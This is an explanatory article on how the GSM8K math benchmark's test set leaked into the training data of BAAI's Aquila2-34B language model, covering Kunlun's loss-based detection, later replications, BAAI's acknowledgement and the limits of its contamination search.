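# The GSM8K test-data leak in BAAI's Aquila2-34B language model

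## What was Aquila2-34B, and what does it mean for test data to leak?

Aquila2-34B is an open language model for Chinese and English that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in October 2023. One of its published scores was on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in English. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to score and compare models. About a month after the release, BAAI (2023) acknowledged on the model card, the page published with a model's weights, that the training data had included the whole GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, and removed the model's GSM8K results. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already reported in *Skywork* that the model predicted those problems far better than new ones of the same kind.

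### The institute and the model

BAAI is a non-profit research institute. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and the city's Haidian District launched it in November 2018, according to Beijing Daily. BAAI's *About Us* lists AI companies, universities and research institutes among its founding members. Before Aquila, its best-known product was WuDao, a very large Chinese language model. Several WuDao researchers went on to lead AI start-ups, according to *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* (Jiang, 2024).

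BAAI released the Aquila2 series on 12 October 2023. It contained models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, which are the numbers that a model's training adjusts. Each size came as a base model and a chat model. The base model had only gone through pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. BAAI made the chat model by training the base model further to hold conversations, so whatever the base model had memorised could carry over.

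Version 1.2 of the 34B models followed on 25 October. BAAI reported that the base model gained 6.9% across its objective tests, with much larger gains of 12% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 28% on OCNLI, a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another. According to the change log in BAAI's *Aquila2-34B* (2023), staff deleted the seven weight files on 25 October and uploaded new ones that day and the next. The name "Aquila2-34B" therefore covers two sets of weights released less than two weeks apart. BAAI's release notes do not describe the change in training that produced the gains. On 30 November BAAI added models with 70 billion parameters, which it labelled experimental.

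Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the training in *Aquila2 Technical Report*. They trained the 34B model on 512 Nvidia A100 processors, tracked its scores on benchmark tasks during training, and adjusted the mixture of data when progress slowed. The training had three phases. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Phase | Tokens | Share of total | Data |
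|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 523 billion | 28% | Mostly web pages, with encyclopedias, papers, books and code |
| Knowledge learning | 1,053 billion | 56% | Less web text, more textbooks and other knowledge-heavy material, added in batches |
| Target-oriented | 298 billion | 16% | Task-specific data, including academic supervised datasets |

The target-oriented phase was meant to get the model to apply what it had learned to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues liken it to fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that usually comes after pre-training. In this phase, BAAI deliberately added academic supervised datasets, in which researchers have paired each question with its correct answer. It also rewrote other material as question-and-answer pairs in several layouts, with and without answer options, and with and without solved examples ahead of the question. Benchmarks pose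 their questions in much the same layouts.

None of this is improper, and BAAI was not the only developer to do it. Wei and colleagues, who built the competing model Skywork-13B at the Chinese company Kunlun, openly described a second stage of pre-training in which exercises and solutions made up about a fifth of the data. But the practice brings a developer's training data very close to the tests. Many benchmarks come from academic datasets, and a team that collects these datasets in bulk has to make sure it takes only the parts meant for training.

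BAAI has not said which training phase included the GSM8K test problems. Its note places them in the "pre-training task dataset", which would fit the target-oriented phase. But Zhang and colleagues list academic datasets and instruction data as sources from the knowledge learning phase onwards, so the phrase could also refer to data from another phase.

### GSM8K and why developers competed on it

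GSM8K stands for "Grade School Math 8K". In a typical problem, printed in OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find how many she sold altogether. The solution takes two steps. Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May, so she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips over both months.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K because language models that did well on other tasks kept failing at multi-step arithmetic. Hired writers composed the problems, which take two to eight steps and require no math beyond early algebra. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. They were hard for models of that time, partly because one mistake usually ruins the rest of a solution. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own experiments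 and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems with ordinary fine-tuning. Their largest model had 175 billion (1.75 × 10^11).

That estimate proved wrong, but two years later models still had plenty of room to improve on the benchmark. *TinyGSM* (2023), a paper on teaching small models to solve such problems, called it the gold standard for grade-school mathematics. The benchmark was also convenient to use. Each problem's final answer is a single number, so a program can mark it, and readers who have never seen the test can understand a score of 50%.

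The scores also set models apart. In the comparison that Wei and colleagues published, eight open models of 13 to 20 billion parameters all scored between 42 and 63 on MMLU. On GSM8K, the seven of them with a result ran from 12.4 to 55.8. The Chinese company Baichuan had moved from 26.6 with its first 13B model to 52.8 with its second, while Meta's LLaMA-2-13B stood at 28.7. A developer who wanted to show that a new model could reason had few better numbers to point to in the autumn of 2023. (That contest is long over. The leaderboard in HyperAI's *Arithmetic Reasoning On Gsm8K* has several entries above 95%.)

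GSM8K scores were also unusually easy to raise. Wei and colleagues took an early version of their model, which had been trained on 500 billion tokens and solved 6.9% of the problems, and trained it on another 1 billion tokens of exercises and solutions. Its score rose to 40.7%, higher than their main model's score after 3 trillion tokens of general text. The extra training added only 0.2% to the number of tokens the early version had been trained on, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages in English and Chinese. So even without a leak, a high GSM8K score could mean that a model reasoned well in general, or that its developer had recently trained it on school exercises.

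### The training split and the test split

OpenAI divided GSM8K into a training split of 7,473 problems and a test split of 1,319. Developers may train on the first but must keep the second for scoring. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the training problems and then counted how many test problems the models solved. The problem about Natalia's clips is in the training split, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) confirms, so developers may train a model on it.

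The rule exists because the score is meant to estimate how well a model solves problems of this kind in general. The 1,319 test problems, whose answers have been public since 2021, serve as a sample. If a model solves 60% of them without having seen them before, it will probably solve about 60% of other similar problems. Training on the 7,473 training problems leaves this inference intact, because the model still has to work out the test problems for itself. To protect the inference, Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems built from a common template, so that practice on the training set would not simply reveal the answers to the test set.

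Training on the test split breaks the inference. Suppose that a model can solve a share *p* of new problems, and that it has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test. It gets all the memorised problems right and solves the others at its usual rate, so its score will be

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*.

A model that can solve half of all new problems and has memorised 30% of the test will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A model that has memorised none of the test but can solve 65% of new problems gets the same score. Nobody can tell the two apart from their scores, or correct for the memorisation afterwards, because nobody knows *m*, the fraction of the test memorised. If *m* reaches 1, the model scores 100% however poor it is at mathematics.

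Training on the training split falls in a grey area between these cases. It gives a model an advantage over models that have not done so, and a table of scores rarely shows which models have. Wei and colleagues considered this a threat to fair comparison because it can lead readers to overestimate a model's general ability. The problem there is unequal preparation, but training on the test split is more serious because it makes the score meaningless even for a single model.

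Contamination is the usual word for the presence of a benchmark's test questions or answers in a model's training data. It does not imply intent. GSM8K's test data could leak by accident because the training and test splits sit in the same public repository, in the same format, and the individual items have no label showing which split they came from. Once somebody has merged the files into a larger collection, a test problem looks like any other math problem. The whole test split takes up about 0.7 megabytes, perhaps 200,000 tokens, which is roughly one token in ten million of Aquila2-34B's training data. A team will not find it by browsing and has to search for the specific test items and remove them, a step called decontamination.

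A test set is so small that a model may also retain very little of it if it appears only once among trillions of training tokens. If the same text appears many times, or late in training, the model may be able to recite it. Contamination means that the training data includes test data, but how much this inflates a score depends on what the model retained. One public register of contamination has a reporting form that similarly distinguishes test sets found in a training corpus from those found in a trained model. bpHigh submitted both Aquila2-34B and its chat version to this register in *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*.

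### Language-modelling loss

Outsiders seldom have access to a developer's training data, so they have to look for traces of a leak in the model itself. The relevant measure here is language-modelling loss, which is averaged over the tokens of a text and is lower when the model predicts them better.

A language model reads a text from left to right and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token was given probability *q*, its surprise is −ln *q*, which is 0 when *q* is 1 and grows as *q* shrinks. The model's loss on a text is the average surprise of the tokens. For example, if a model gave the tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their surprises are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80.

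Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability per token (strictly, the geometric mean). For the three-token text it is about 0.45. A loss of 0.78 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.46, and a loss of 1.29 to about 0.28. Because probabilities multiply across tokens, a model with the lower loss assigns a 100-token passage about 10^22 times the probability that a model with the higher loss does.

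Skill at mathematics can lower a model's loss only to a point, because the writer of a problem makes choices that can't be calculated. A competent model will give 24 a very high probability after "48 / 2 =", but it can't work out in advance that the girl is called Natalia, that she sells clips, or that she has 48 friends. A model that has seen the problem often enough in training may still predict these details, so an unusually low loss on a particular set of problems suggests memory rather than ability.

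A model's loss can change without a change in its benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues saw Aquila2-34B's training loss fall sharply after roughly 1,500 billion tokens, near the start of the target-oriented phase, with no immediate change in its benchmark results. They attributed the fall to the kind of data used in training at that point. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so a loss means little unless it is compared with the loss on a similar text.

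The natural comparison for a benchmark is a reference set of newly written problems in the same style, which cannot have been in the model's training data. If the styles match, a model trained on neither set should have about the same loss on both. The two losses used as examples above are Wei and colleagues' measurements for Aquila2-34B, which were 0.78 on samples from GSM8K's test split and 1.29 on their reference set.

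## How was the leak found, and how strong is the evidence?

The two losses come from a short passage in the technical report on Skywork-13B, which Kunlun released on 30 October 2023. BAAI's later acknowledgement is more direct evidence of the leak, because only BAAI could search the training data. Kunlun's figures came out more than two weeks before BAAI added its note to the model card, and they give some idea of how much of the test the model retained.

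### The Skywork test

Wei and colleagues were not investigating Aquila2-34B in particular. They wanted to know how common it was for developers to pre-train on material that closely resembles a benchmark, and they tested 14 models, including their own. GSM8K suited them because of its official splits and full worked solutions. (It is also hard to improve on by other means, which makes it tempting to train on the benchmark itself, as *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language* (2024) points out.)

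They took samples from three sets of problems, joined each question to its solution, and measured every model's loss on the resulting text. This gave three numbers per model:

- L_train, the loss on GSM8K's training split
- L_test, the loss on its test split
- L_ref, the loss on a reference set that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had written in the style of GSM8K

The three should be about equal for a model that has seen none of the problems, so Wei and colleagues looked at two differences:

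Δ1 = L_test − L_ref

Δ2 = L_test − L_train

If Δ1 is well below zero, the model predicts the official test problems better than new ones, which suggests that test data leaked. If Δ2 is well above zero, the model predicts the training problems better than the test problems, which suggests heavy training on the training split. For Aquila2-34B the results were

Δ1 = 0.78 − 1.29 = −0.51

Δ2 = 0.78 − 0.39 = 0.39

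The full results follow, starting with the lowest Δ1.

| Model | L_train | L_test | L_ref | Δ1 | Δ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 | −0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 | −0.11 | 0.61 |
| InternLM-7B | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.27 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
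| InternLM-20B | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MOSS-7B | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Xverse-13B | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Baichuan-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

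The last two rows are identical in every column, which may be a copying error. It makes no difference to the result for Aquila2-34B.

### Why only Aquila2-34B stood out

LLaMA2-13B has probably seen none of the problems, and its three losses lie within 0.05 of each other. Qwen-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted the training problems far better than the test problems, but the test problems only slightly better than the new ones. Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM3-6B show the same pattern more weakly, with a Δ1 close to zero. Wei and colleagues inferred that these three models, together with Qwen-7B and Aquila2-34B, may have been trained extensively on the training split or similar data, which developers are allowed to do.

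Aquila2-34B was the only model that also predicted the test problems much better than the new ones. Its gap was more than four times the next largest. The other 13 models had Δ1 values between −0.11 and 0.05, with an average very close to zero.

Greater skill at mathematics would not explain this, because Aquila2-34B had the lowest loss of all 14 models on the test split but only the eighth lowest on the reference set, behind several models less than half its size. Ranking models by loss is rough because they split text into tokens differently. Δ1 and Δ2 mostly avoid this problem, since they compare a model with itself. Aquila2-34B was also not unusually good at predicting text in general. Wei and colleagues ranked it eleventh of 13 models in a separate comparison on Chinese web pages published after 1 September 2023.

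Heavy use of the training split is a more plausible explanation, since it could teach a model GSM8K's phrasing and layout and so make the official test problems a little easier to predict. This may be why Qwen-14B has a slightly negative Δ1 of −0.11. But it can't explain Aquila2-34B's Δ1 of −0.51, because the two models had nearly the same loss on the training split (0.42 for Qwen-14B and 0.39 for Aquila2-34B).

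Δ2 also understates how well Aquila2-34B memorized the training split, because a leak of the test split lowers L_test and therefore Δ2. The model's loss was 1.29 on the reference set and 0.39 on the training split, a gap of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for Qwen-14B. Aquila2-34B therefore appears to have memorized both splits, but the training split better. One possible reason is that the training problems were repeated more often during training. Wei and colleagues note that developers often train on high-quality data several times. A public training set can also appear in more than one of the collections a developer gathers.

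Wei and colleagues were cautious and never wrote that BAAI had trained on the test split. They wrote that "one particular anomaly" in the Δ1 column would be interesting to study further, but did not name the model in that sentence. Under their table, they described a low Δ1 as a sign of possible leakage.

### Objections to the test

The reference set is the weak point because GPT-4 wrote it, while people wrote GSM8K, and the two could differ in style or difficulty. If the reference problems were harder to predict, L_ref would be too high, and a model that was never trained on the test data would appear to have been.

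Six of the other models show no sign of training on either split, with a Δ2 of −0.01, and all six had slightly lower loss on the reference set than on the test split. A general difference in difficulty would therefore have made Aquila2-34B's gap look smaller. The reference set may still have been unusually hard for Aquila2-34B alone, for example because other developers had trained on more text written by GPT-4 or similar models. That might explain part of the gap, but LLaMA2-13B and the older Baichuan-13B had even higher losses on the reference set and no gap in that direction.

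Wei and colleagues also give neither the number of problems they sampled nor a margin of error. A difference of 0.05 may therefore be due to chance, but 0.51 is much harder to explain that way when 13 other models were within 0.11 of zero.

Kunlun was also a competitor, and the same report presents its own model, Skywork-13B, as the best of its group on GSM8K. Skywork-13B's row in the table shows no sign of a leak, but Kunlun had trained the model on school exercises, which the test cannot detect. Training on many similar exercises, without using either official split, lowers all three losses together and leaves both differences near zero. The table therefore should not be read as a ranking of honesty. This limitation does not weaken the result for Aquila2-34B, and Kunlun published its reference set, so others could repeat the measurement.

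The most important limitation is that a model can have a low loss without scoring well. The loss covers every token in the question and the solution, while the score depends only on the final number. A model might have memorized that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends and still get the sum wrong. Wei and colleagues warn that loss on one kind of text may not predict performance on a given task.

Aquila2-34B's average loss on the test problems, 0.78, is 57% of the way from its loss on new problems (1.29) to its loss on training problems (0.39). The model could have reached that average by remembering 57% of the test problems as fully as it remembered the training problems and the rest not at all, or by partly remembering all of them. These possibilities would have different effects on its score, and Kunlun's averages don't show which one happened.

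### A repetition with a smaller gap

*Data Contamination Assessment*, part of the manual for OpenCompass, an open-source platform that tests language models, gives figures for eight models on the same three sets, including Kunlun's reference set. The manual labels them as perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss. But several are below 1, the lowest possible perplexity, so the figures must be losses.

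| Model | Training | Test | Reference | Δ1, OpenCompass | Δ1, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.35 | −0.19 | −0.51 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.27 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.19 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.35 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Yi-6B | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | −0.01 | not tested |
| InternLM-7B | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
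| InternLM-20B | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

In OpenCompass's test, Aquila2-34B still has the largest gap, but it is less than half the gap Kunlun measured and not far from Qwen-14B's. Qwen-7B's figure moved by 0.16 between the two tests, so a gap of 0.19 would be weak evidence on its own. OpenCompass presents the figures as an example of the program's output and draws no conclusions about the models. Because OpenCompass used Kunlun's reference set, any flaw in that set would affect both tests.

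In OpenCompass's test, Aquila2-34B's losses on the two official splits were both almost 0.4 higher than in Kunlun's, while its loss on the reference set was only 0.06 higher. The model therefore showed weaker signs of having memorized GSM8K, although it predicted new problems about as well. The two groups may have tested different versions, since BAAI had replaced the model's weights a few days before Kunlun's report and neither group states which weights it used. The layout of the text may also have played a part, because a model predicts a memorized passage better when it is laid out as it was in training.

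### A leaderboard score of 0.61%

Hugging Face, which hosts BAAI's model pages, tested open models itself for a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In January 2024 it recorded a GSM8K score of 0.61% for Aquila2-34B, or 8 problems out of 1,319. This result seems at first to contradict the evidence of a leak, because a model that had seen the test would be unlikely to score so low.

In *Inquiry Regarding Accuracy Calculation for GSM8K Metric*, the user qwerwxy used the file of detailed results to calculate an accuracy of 56.25%, or 742 problems correct. The leaderboard's staff replied that the scoring program requires the final answer in a specific format, after a row of hash signs, and penalises models that answer differently. The recorded 0.61% therefore probably reflects the format of the model's answers more than its mathematical ability. But the staff gave this as a general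 explanation and did not confirm the new figure. The user did not explain how the recount worked, and the staff closed the discussion after a week without further replies.

If 56.25% is about right, it suggests that the model had not memorised most of the answers. The score is close to the 55.8 that Kunlun reported for Skywork-13B, which showed no sign of a leak. If *m* is the share of answers the model had memorised and *p* is the share of new problems it can solve, its score should be *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*. A score of 56.25% then means that *m* is at most 56.25%, and is that high only if the model can't solve any new problems. If it could solve 40% of new problems, *m* would be about 27%. The 40% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a figure for *p*.

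The formatting failure also suggests that Aquila2-34B was not reciting GSM8K's official solutions word for word. Those solutions end with the marker that the scoring program looks for, so a model that recited them exactly would have passed. Aquila2-34B almost never passed, although the copies in BAAI's training data may have had a different layout.

### Who found the leak first?

Kunlun was the first to publish evidence of the leak, but it is unclear who discovered it first. According to BAAI's change log, BAAI added its note to the base model's card on 16 November 2023, 17 days after Kunlun's report. BAAI's *AquilaChat2-34B* (2023) has a similar log for the chat model's Chinese card, which shows no edits between 26 October and 16 November.

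BAAI may have known about the leak before 16 November, when it added the note to the model card. That edit added nine lines and deleted none, so it did not remove any written scores. On 8 November, BAAI staff had uploaded two files that the change log does not describe. If these were new charts without the GSM8K results, BAAI knew about the problem at least a week before it added the note. BAAI also published the note on GitHub, without a date. Its dated list of news about the models there has entries for 10 and 30 November but none for the leak.

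The closest evidence that users raised the matter is a discussion on one of BAAI's model pages. In *效果非常非常差* ("The results are very, very bad"), lucasjin (2023) complained about a model's performance. BAAI replied that its own tests before the release had gone differently, and asked for examples. It last edited this reply on 27 October, three days before Kunlun's report. In a later, undated reply, BAAI said that GSM8K "has been removed from results". The written messages before that reply do not mention GSM8K, so it is unclear from them whether a user asked about the benchmark or BAAI brought it up.

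BAAI's accounts credit BAAI with finding the leak. The note on the model card begins "We have discovered", and in August 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote that "our evaluation process" had identified the test data. Neither passage mentions Kunlun or dates the discovery. Both would be accurate whether BAAI found the problem independently or somebody there read Kunlun's report and then searched the training data, which outsiders could not do. BAAI's process did not catch the leak before the model was released with a GSM8K score on 12 October.

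No known dated commit, GitHub issue or Chinese press report shows when BAAI first learned of the leak, or whether Kunlun's report prompted its search. Later listings do not help settle this. When bpHigh added the two 34B models to the public register of contamination in 2024, the only evidence was BAAI's own note.

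## What did BAAI say and change, and did its check settle the matter?

In a note it added to the model card on 16 November 2023, BAAI traced the leak to "mathematical dataset A", a collection of more than 2 million samples recommended by a team it had worked with several times. The dataset contained all 1,319 GSM8K test problems in untreated form, and nobody had searched for them before BAAI used the dataset for training.

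### How the test problems got through

The test problems made up less than 0.07% of dataset A, or about one sample in 1,500, so catching them depended on automated checks.

According to the note, "the team" had carried out only routine deduplication and quality checks. Deduplication compares the texts in a training collection with one another and deletes surplus copies. It always keeps one copy of each text, so it cannot rid the collection of a GSM8K test problem.

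Quality checks are no better suited to catching leaked test problems, and may even favour them, because GSM8K's carefully written problems and worked solutions are the kind of material a quality filter is meant to keep.

Decontamination starts from the benchmark instead. It often searches the training data for long runs of words that match a test question, so it can find a test problem even if the data contains only one copy. Searching 2 million samples for 1,319 public problems would have been easy.

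Zhang and colleagues describe BAAI's general process for preparing data. Staff gathered material from the internet and collaborators, deduplicated it, and filtered it for quality. They also trained a model to filter out risky content, such as personal data and advertising. The description includes no step that compares the data with benchmarks.

BAAI's wording leaves it slightly unclear who made the mistake. BAAI wrote that "the team" ran only routine checks, which probably means the partner, since BAAI calls itself "our team" in the next paragraph. But BAAI also wrote that it had learned from the error of not thoroughly checking the source of external data, which sounds like an admission of its own failure. BAAI wrote that the partner had recommended dataset A, but the partner may not have built it, and it may have been a public collection that other developers used too.

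### Two versions of the note

BAAI later revised the note. Both versions explain the cause in the same words but describe BAAI's later search differently. In the original, BAAI said it was still searching "all 2 trillion tokens" of its data for various test sets (the three training phases add up to 1.87 trillion). It had so far found no test data from MMLU or CMMLU, a similar exam in Chinese. In the revised version, which is still on the chat model's card, BAAI wrote that it had investigated all the data and listed 21 benchmarks. It removed the sentence about what it had found and gave no result for any of the 21.

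Neither the revised note nor the technical report states that BAAI's search found no other test data. BAAI seems to have found none, since it withdrew only the GSM8K scores, and in August 2024 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged contamination only for GSM8K.

BAAI probably revised the note very soon after adding it. BAAI's *Commit History* lists two edits to the base model's English card on 16 November 2023, the first of which added the note. It lists no others up to 7 June 2024, and the revised wording was on the card when BAAI later rewrote the page. If the second edit was the revision, BAAI went from reporting an unfinished search to reporting a finished one within a day, which is possible because the search may have been running for some time before BAAI first mentioned it.

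The 21 benchmarks BAAI named are in the same order as the rows of the results table in the technical report, and the only addition is C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. BAAI seems to have checked the benchmarks it had used to compare its base models with others. It did not name the six reasoning tests, such as bAbI and CLUTRR, on which it described its chat models as a close runner-up to GPT-4. BAAI introduced the list with the word "including", so it may have checked more benchmarks than it named.

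BAAI has not described how it searched. A search for exact copies is simple, but it misses test questions that have been translated, reworded or laid out differently. This matters for Aquila2-34B because the model is bilingual, and especially because BAAI had rewritten part of its data as question-and-answer pairs in several layouts. A looser search catches more of these cases but also flags harmless overlaps, such as stock phrases. Even a clear statement that BAAI had found nothing would be hard to assess without knowing what it counted as a match.

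### What happened to the model

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25–26 October 2023 | BAAI released version 1.2 with new weights |
| 16 November 2023 | BAAI added the note about the leak, and probably revised it the same day |
| 15 January 2024 | BAAI edited a configuration file |
| June 2024 | BAAI announced an updated model and rewrote the card without the note |
| August 2024 | Zhang and colleagues advised readers to exclude the GSM8K results |

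Version 1.2 came out five days before Kunlun's report, so it was not a response to it. BAAI (2023) described the new version on the Chinese card as a comprehensive upgrade that drew on experience with the initial version, and did not mention a leak there. The English card described it as "based on the previous" model (BAAI, 2023), so anything the earlier model had memorised could carry over.

There is no sign that BAAI withdrew or paused the model after it confirmed the leak. Neither step appears in the news list BAAI kept on GitHub, and two weeks after the note BAAI released its experimental 70B models. Leaving the model available was defensible, because the leak spoiled one measurement of the model but did not make it unsafe or useless. However, BAAI did not state whether it had also trained the 7B and 70B models on dataset A. Zhang and colleagues refer only to "Aquila2's" GSM8K results,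 without giving a model size.

BAAI's next substantial change was an updated Aquila2-34B, announced in an entry dated 6 June 2024. The new version had a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 143,000 entries instead of 100,000. It could also process texts of 8,192 tokens, up from 2,048. A model has to learn what new tokens mean, so BAAI must have trained this version further or from scratch. BAAI did not state which it had done, what data it had used, or whether it had removed the GSM8K problems from that data, so the update may or may not have fixed the leak.

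When BAAI announced the update, it also deleted the note and the results chart from the base model's card. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, because the new text had a heading on how to use "Aquila2-7B" and linked to that model's Chinese card and licence. Staff had probably copied the smaller model's page. BAAI (2024) later corrected the heading and added a citation of the technical report, but did not restore the note.

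As a result, the base model's English card no longer includes a warning about the leak, although the chat model's card does. The public register of contamination has also lost part of its evidence, because bpHigh cited both cards when adding the two models, and the link to the base model's card now leads to a page with no mention of GSM8K. The entry does, however, include a screenshot from May 2024.

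BAAI also could not stop others from scoring the model on GSM8K, as Hugging Face's leaderboard did in January 2024. That March, one of the leaderboard's automated accounts proposed adding evaluation results to the model card, as a branch of BAAI's *Commit History* shows. The proposed change is not in the main history up to 7 June 2024, so BAAI had apparently not accepted it by then.

### The technical report and the missing benchmark

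Zhang and colleagues discuss the leak in a short limitations section of the technical report. They call the inclusion of the test data inadvertent, write that it "potentially compromises" the GSM8K results, and recommend leaving those results out of comparisons. They do not mention dataset A, the partner or the search of the training data. The model card had included more detail about the cause nine months earlier.

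The technical report also says that BAAI re-evaluated the models on alternative benchmarks to mitigate the problem. It names two, WMT22, which tests translation from English into Chinese, and CLUEWSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a Chinese pronoun refers to. Neither can replace GSM8K, because neither measures mathematics. The report also describes the original model, with its vocabulary of 100,000, even though BAAI had announced the updated version two months earlier, so it does not show whether the updated version has the same problem.

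The number of benchmarks is inconsistent too. Zhang and colleagues claim results on 21 datasets, but their table has 20. Their text names 22, including GSM8K. Leaving out GSM8K gives the 21 they claim, but the table also omits C-Eval. They must have had C-Eval scores at some point, because they describe the models' results on it as close. They do not explain the omission, and no known page from BAAI or OpenCompass states a C-Eval score for Aquila2-34B in its text.

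BAAI may have found C-Eval test data in its search and dropped the score, as it had with GSM8K. An editing mistake is at least as plausible, because the same few pages contain other mistakes. BAAI also announced the GSM8K problem openly, so it would be odd for it to handle a second one silently while still listing C-Eval among the benchmarks it had investigated.

Zhang and colleagues give Aquila2-34B's mean score as 68.09 in the text and 72.20 in the table. The correct average of the table's 20 rows is 72.20. The missing C-Eval score can't explain the difference, because it would have to be negative to lower the average to 68.09. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version of the model or the paper.

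A second mistake changes which model leads on the English tests. The table gives Aquila2-34B an English average of 68.63, ahead of LLaMA-2-70B's 67.15, but these averages can be reproduced from the individual scores only by counting OCNLI, a Chinese test, as English. Without OCNLI, LLaMA-2-70B leads by 68.1 to 67.5. Aquila2-34B still has the higher average over all the tests that both models took.

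A clear search result would have been especially useful for C-Eval, because some of its questions and answers are on the web. In sample results from OpenCompass, Qwen-7B correctly answered 59.0% of the C-Eval questions that a search had not found online and 67.8% of those it had found together with their answers, although the second group may have been easier. Any developer that trains on large amounts of web text, as BAAI did, could pick up such questions without downloading the benchmark.

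### How far the other scores can be trusted

Some of the remaining scores are unusually high. On OCNLI, Aquila2-34B scored 79.92, while the best model from another developer in the table scored 62.90. On CSL, a test based on Chinese scientific papers, it scored 69.19 against 54.60. BAAI's experimental 70B model had similar leads on both.

These leads do not show that test data leaked. A leak of the test split could produce them, but so could training on a benchmark's training split, and BAAI openly trained on academic supervised datasets. BAAI's search could help tell these explanations apart, but BAAI published no result for either benchmark.

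Outsiders can't repeat the search without the training data. Zhang and colleagues write in their conclusion that they have open-sourced "code, weights, and data", but their abstract links only to the code and weights. BAAI has not released dataset A or a list of the matches it found.

Outsiders could still test the model without its training data. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a way to do this for multiple-choice benchmarks. Four answer options can be arranged in 24 orders. A model that has not seen the question is unlikely to give one order a much higher probability than the others, but a model that has memorised it will tend to favour the order it saw in training. The paper applies the method to 31 open models and four benchmarks.

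This kind of test could be run on MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval, using Aquila2-34B's original weights. A strong preference for the official order would cast doubt on BAAI's search. Finding no such preference would be weaker evidence that the search was right, since a leak may not leave a trace in the model.

BAAI deserves credit for confirming that the entire GSM8K test set had been in its training data. Kunlun's measurements could only suggest a leak, and BAAI could have dropped the scores without comment. It also explained which check had been missing and put the explanation on the model cards, where users were likely to see it. Its account of the cause is fairly credible because it was embarrassing to publish and fits the outside measurements. Its assurance about the other benchmarks deserves less weight because it rests on a search that BAAI did not describe, with no final result.

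The name of dataset A was the most useful detail that BAAI withheld. The partner may have recommended it to other teams, and any team that had used the dataset would have had good reason to search its own training data for GSM8K.

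## What did the episode show about contamination in Chinese model releases?

The Aquila2-34B leak was an extreme case of a common problem. Many developers trained on material similar to the benchmarks they reported, and few explained what they had used. Chinese researchers did much of the work to measure the overlap, and one team published an experiment on deliberate leaks in November 2023, the same month BAAI added its note.

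### Leaking a benchmark on purpose

In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Renmin University of China, further trained four open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on benchmark data. They began with MMLU's training set, then used the training sets of every benchmark in the study, then added the test prompts (the instructions and solved examples that precede each test question), and finally added the test questions. The scores below are for the largest model, LLaMA-2-7B, and include CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

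| Extra training data | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| MMLU training set | 51.6 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| All training sets | 52.2 | 69.6 | 23.9 |
| All training sets and test prompts | 56.0 | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| All of these and the test sets | 96.3 | 99.3 | 37.6 |

The leak made the multiple-choice scores almost perfect, but LLaMA-2-7B still failed most of the GSM8K problems it had just trained on. Another model in the study, phi-1.5, fell from 28.5 to 22.8 on GSM8K. Partial memory helps much less on GSM8K, where a model has to write out several steps and arrive at the right number, than on a multiple-choice test, where it only has to remember the right option. A user's recount of Aquila2-34B's GSM8K answers gave about 56%, and this experiment shows that such a middling score is compatible with a leak of the whole test set.

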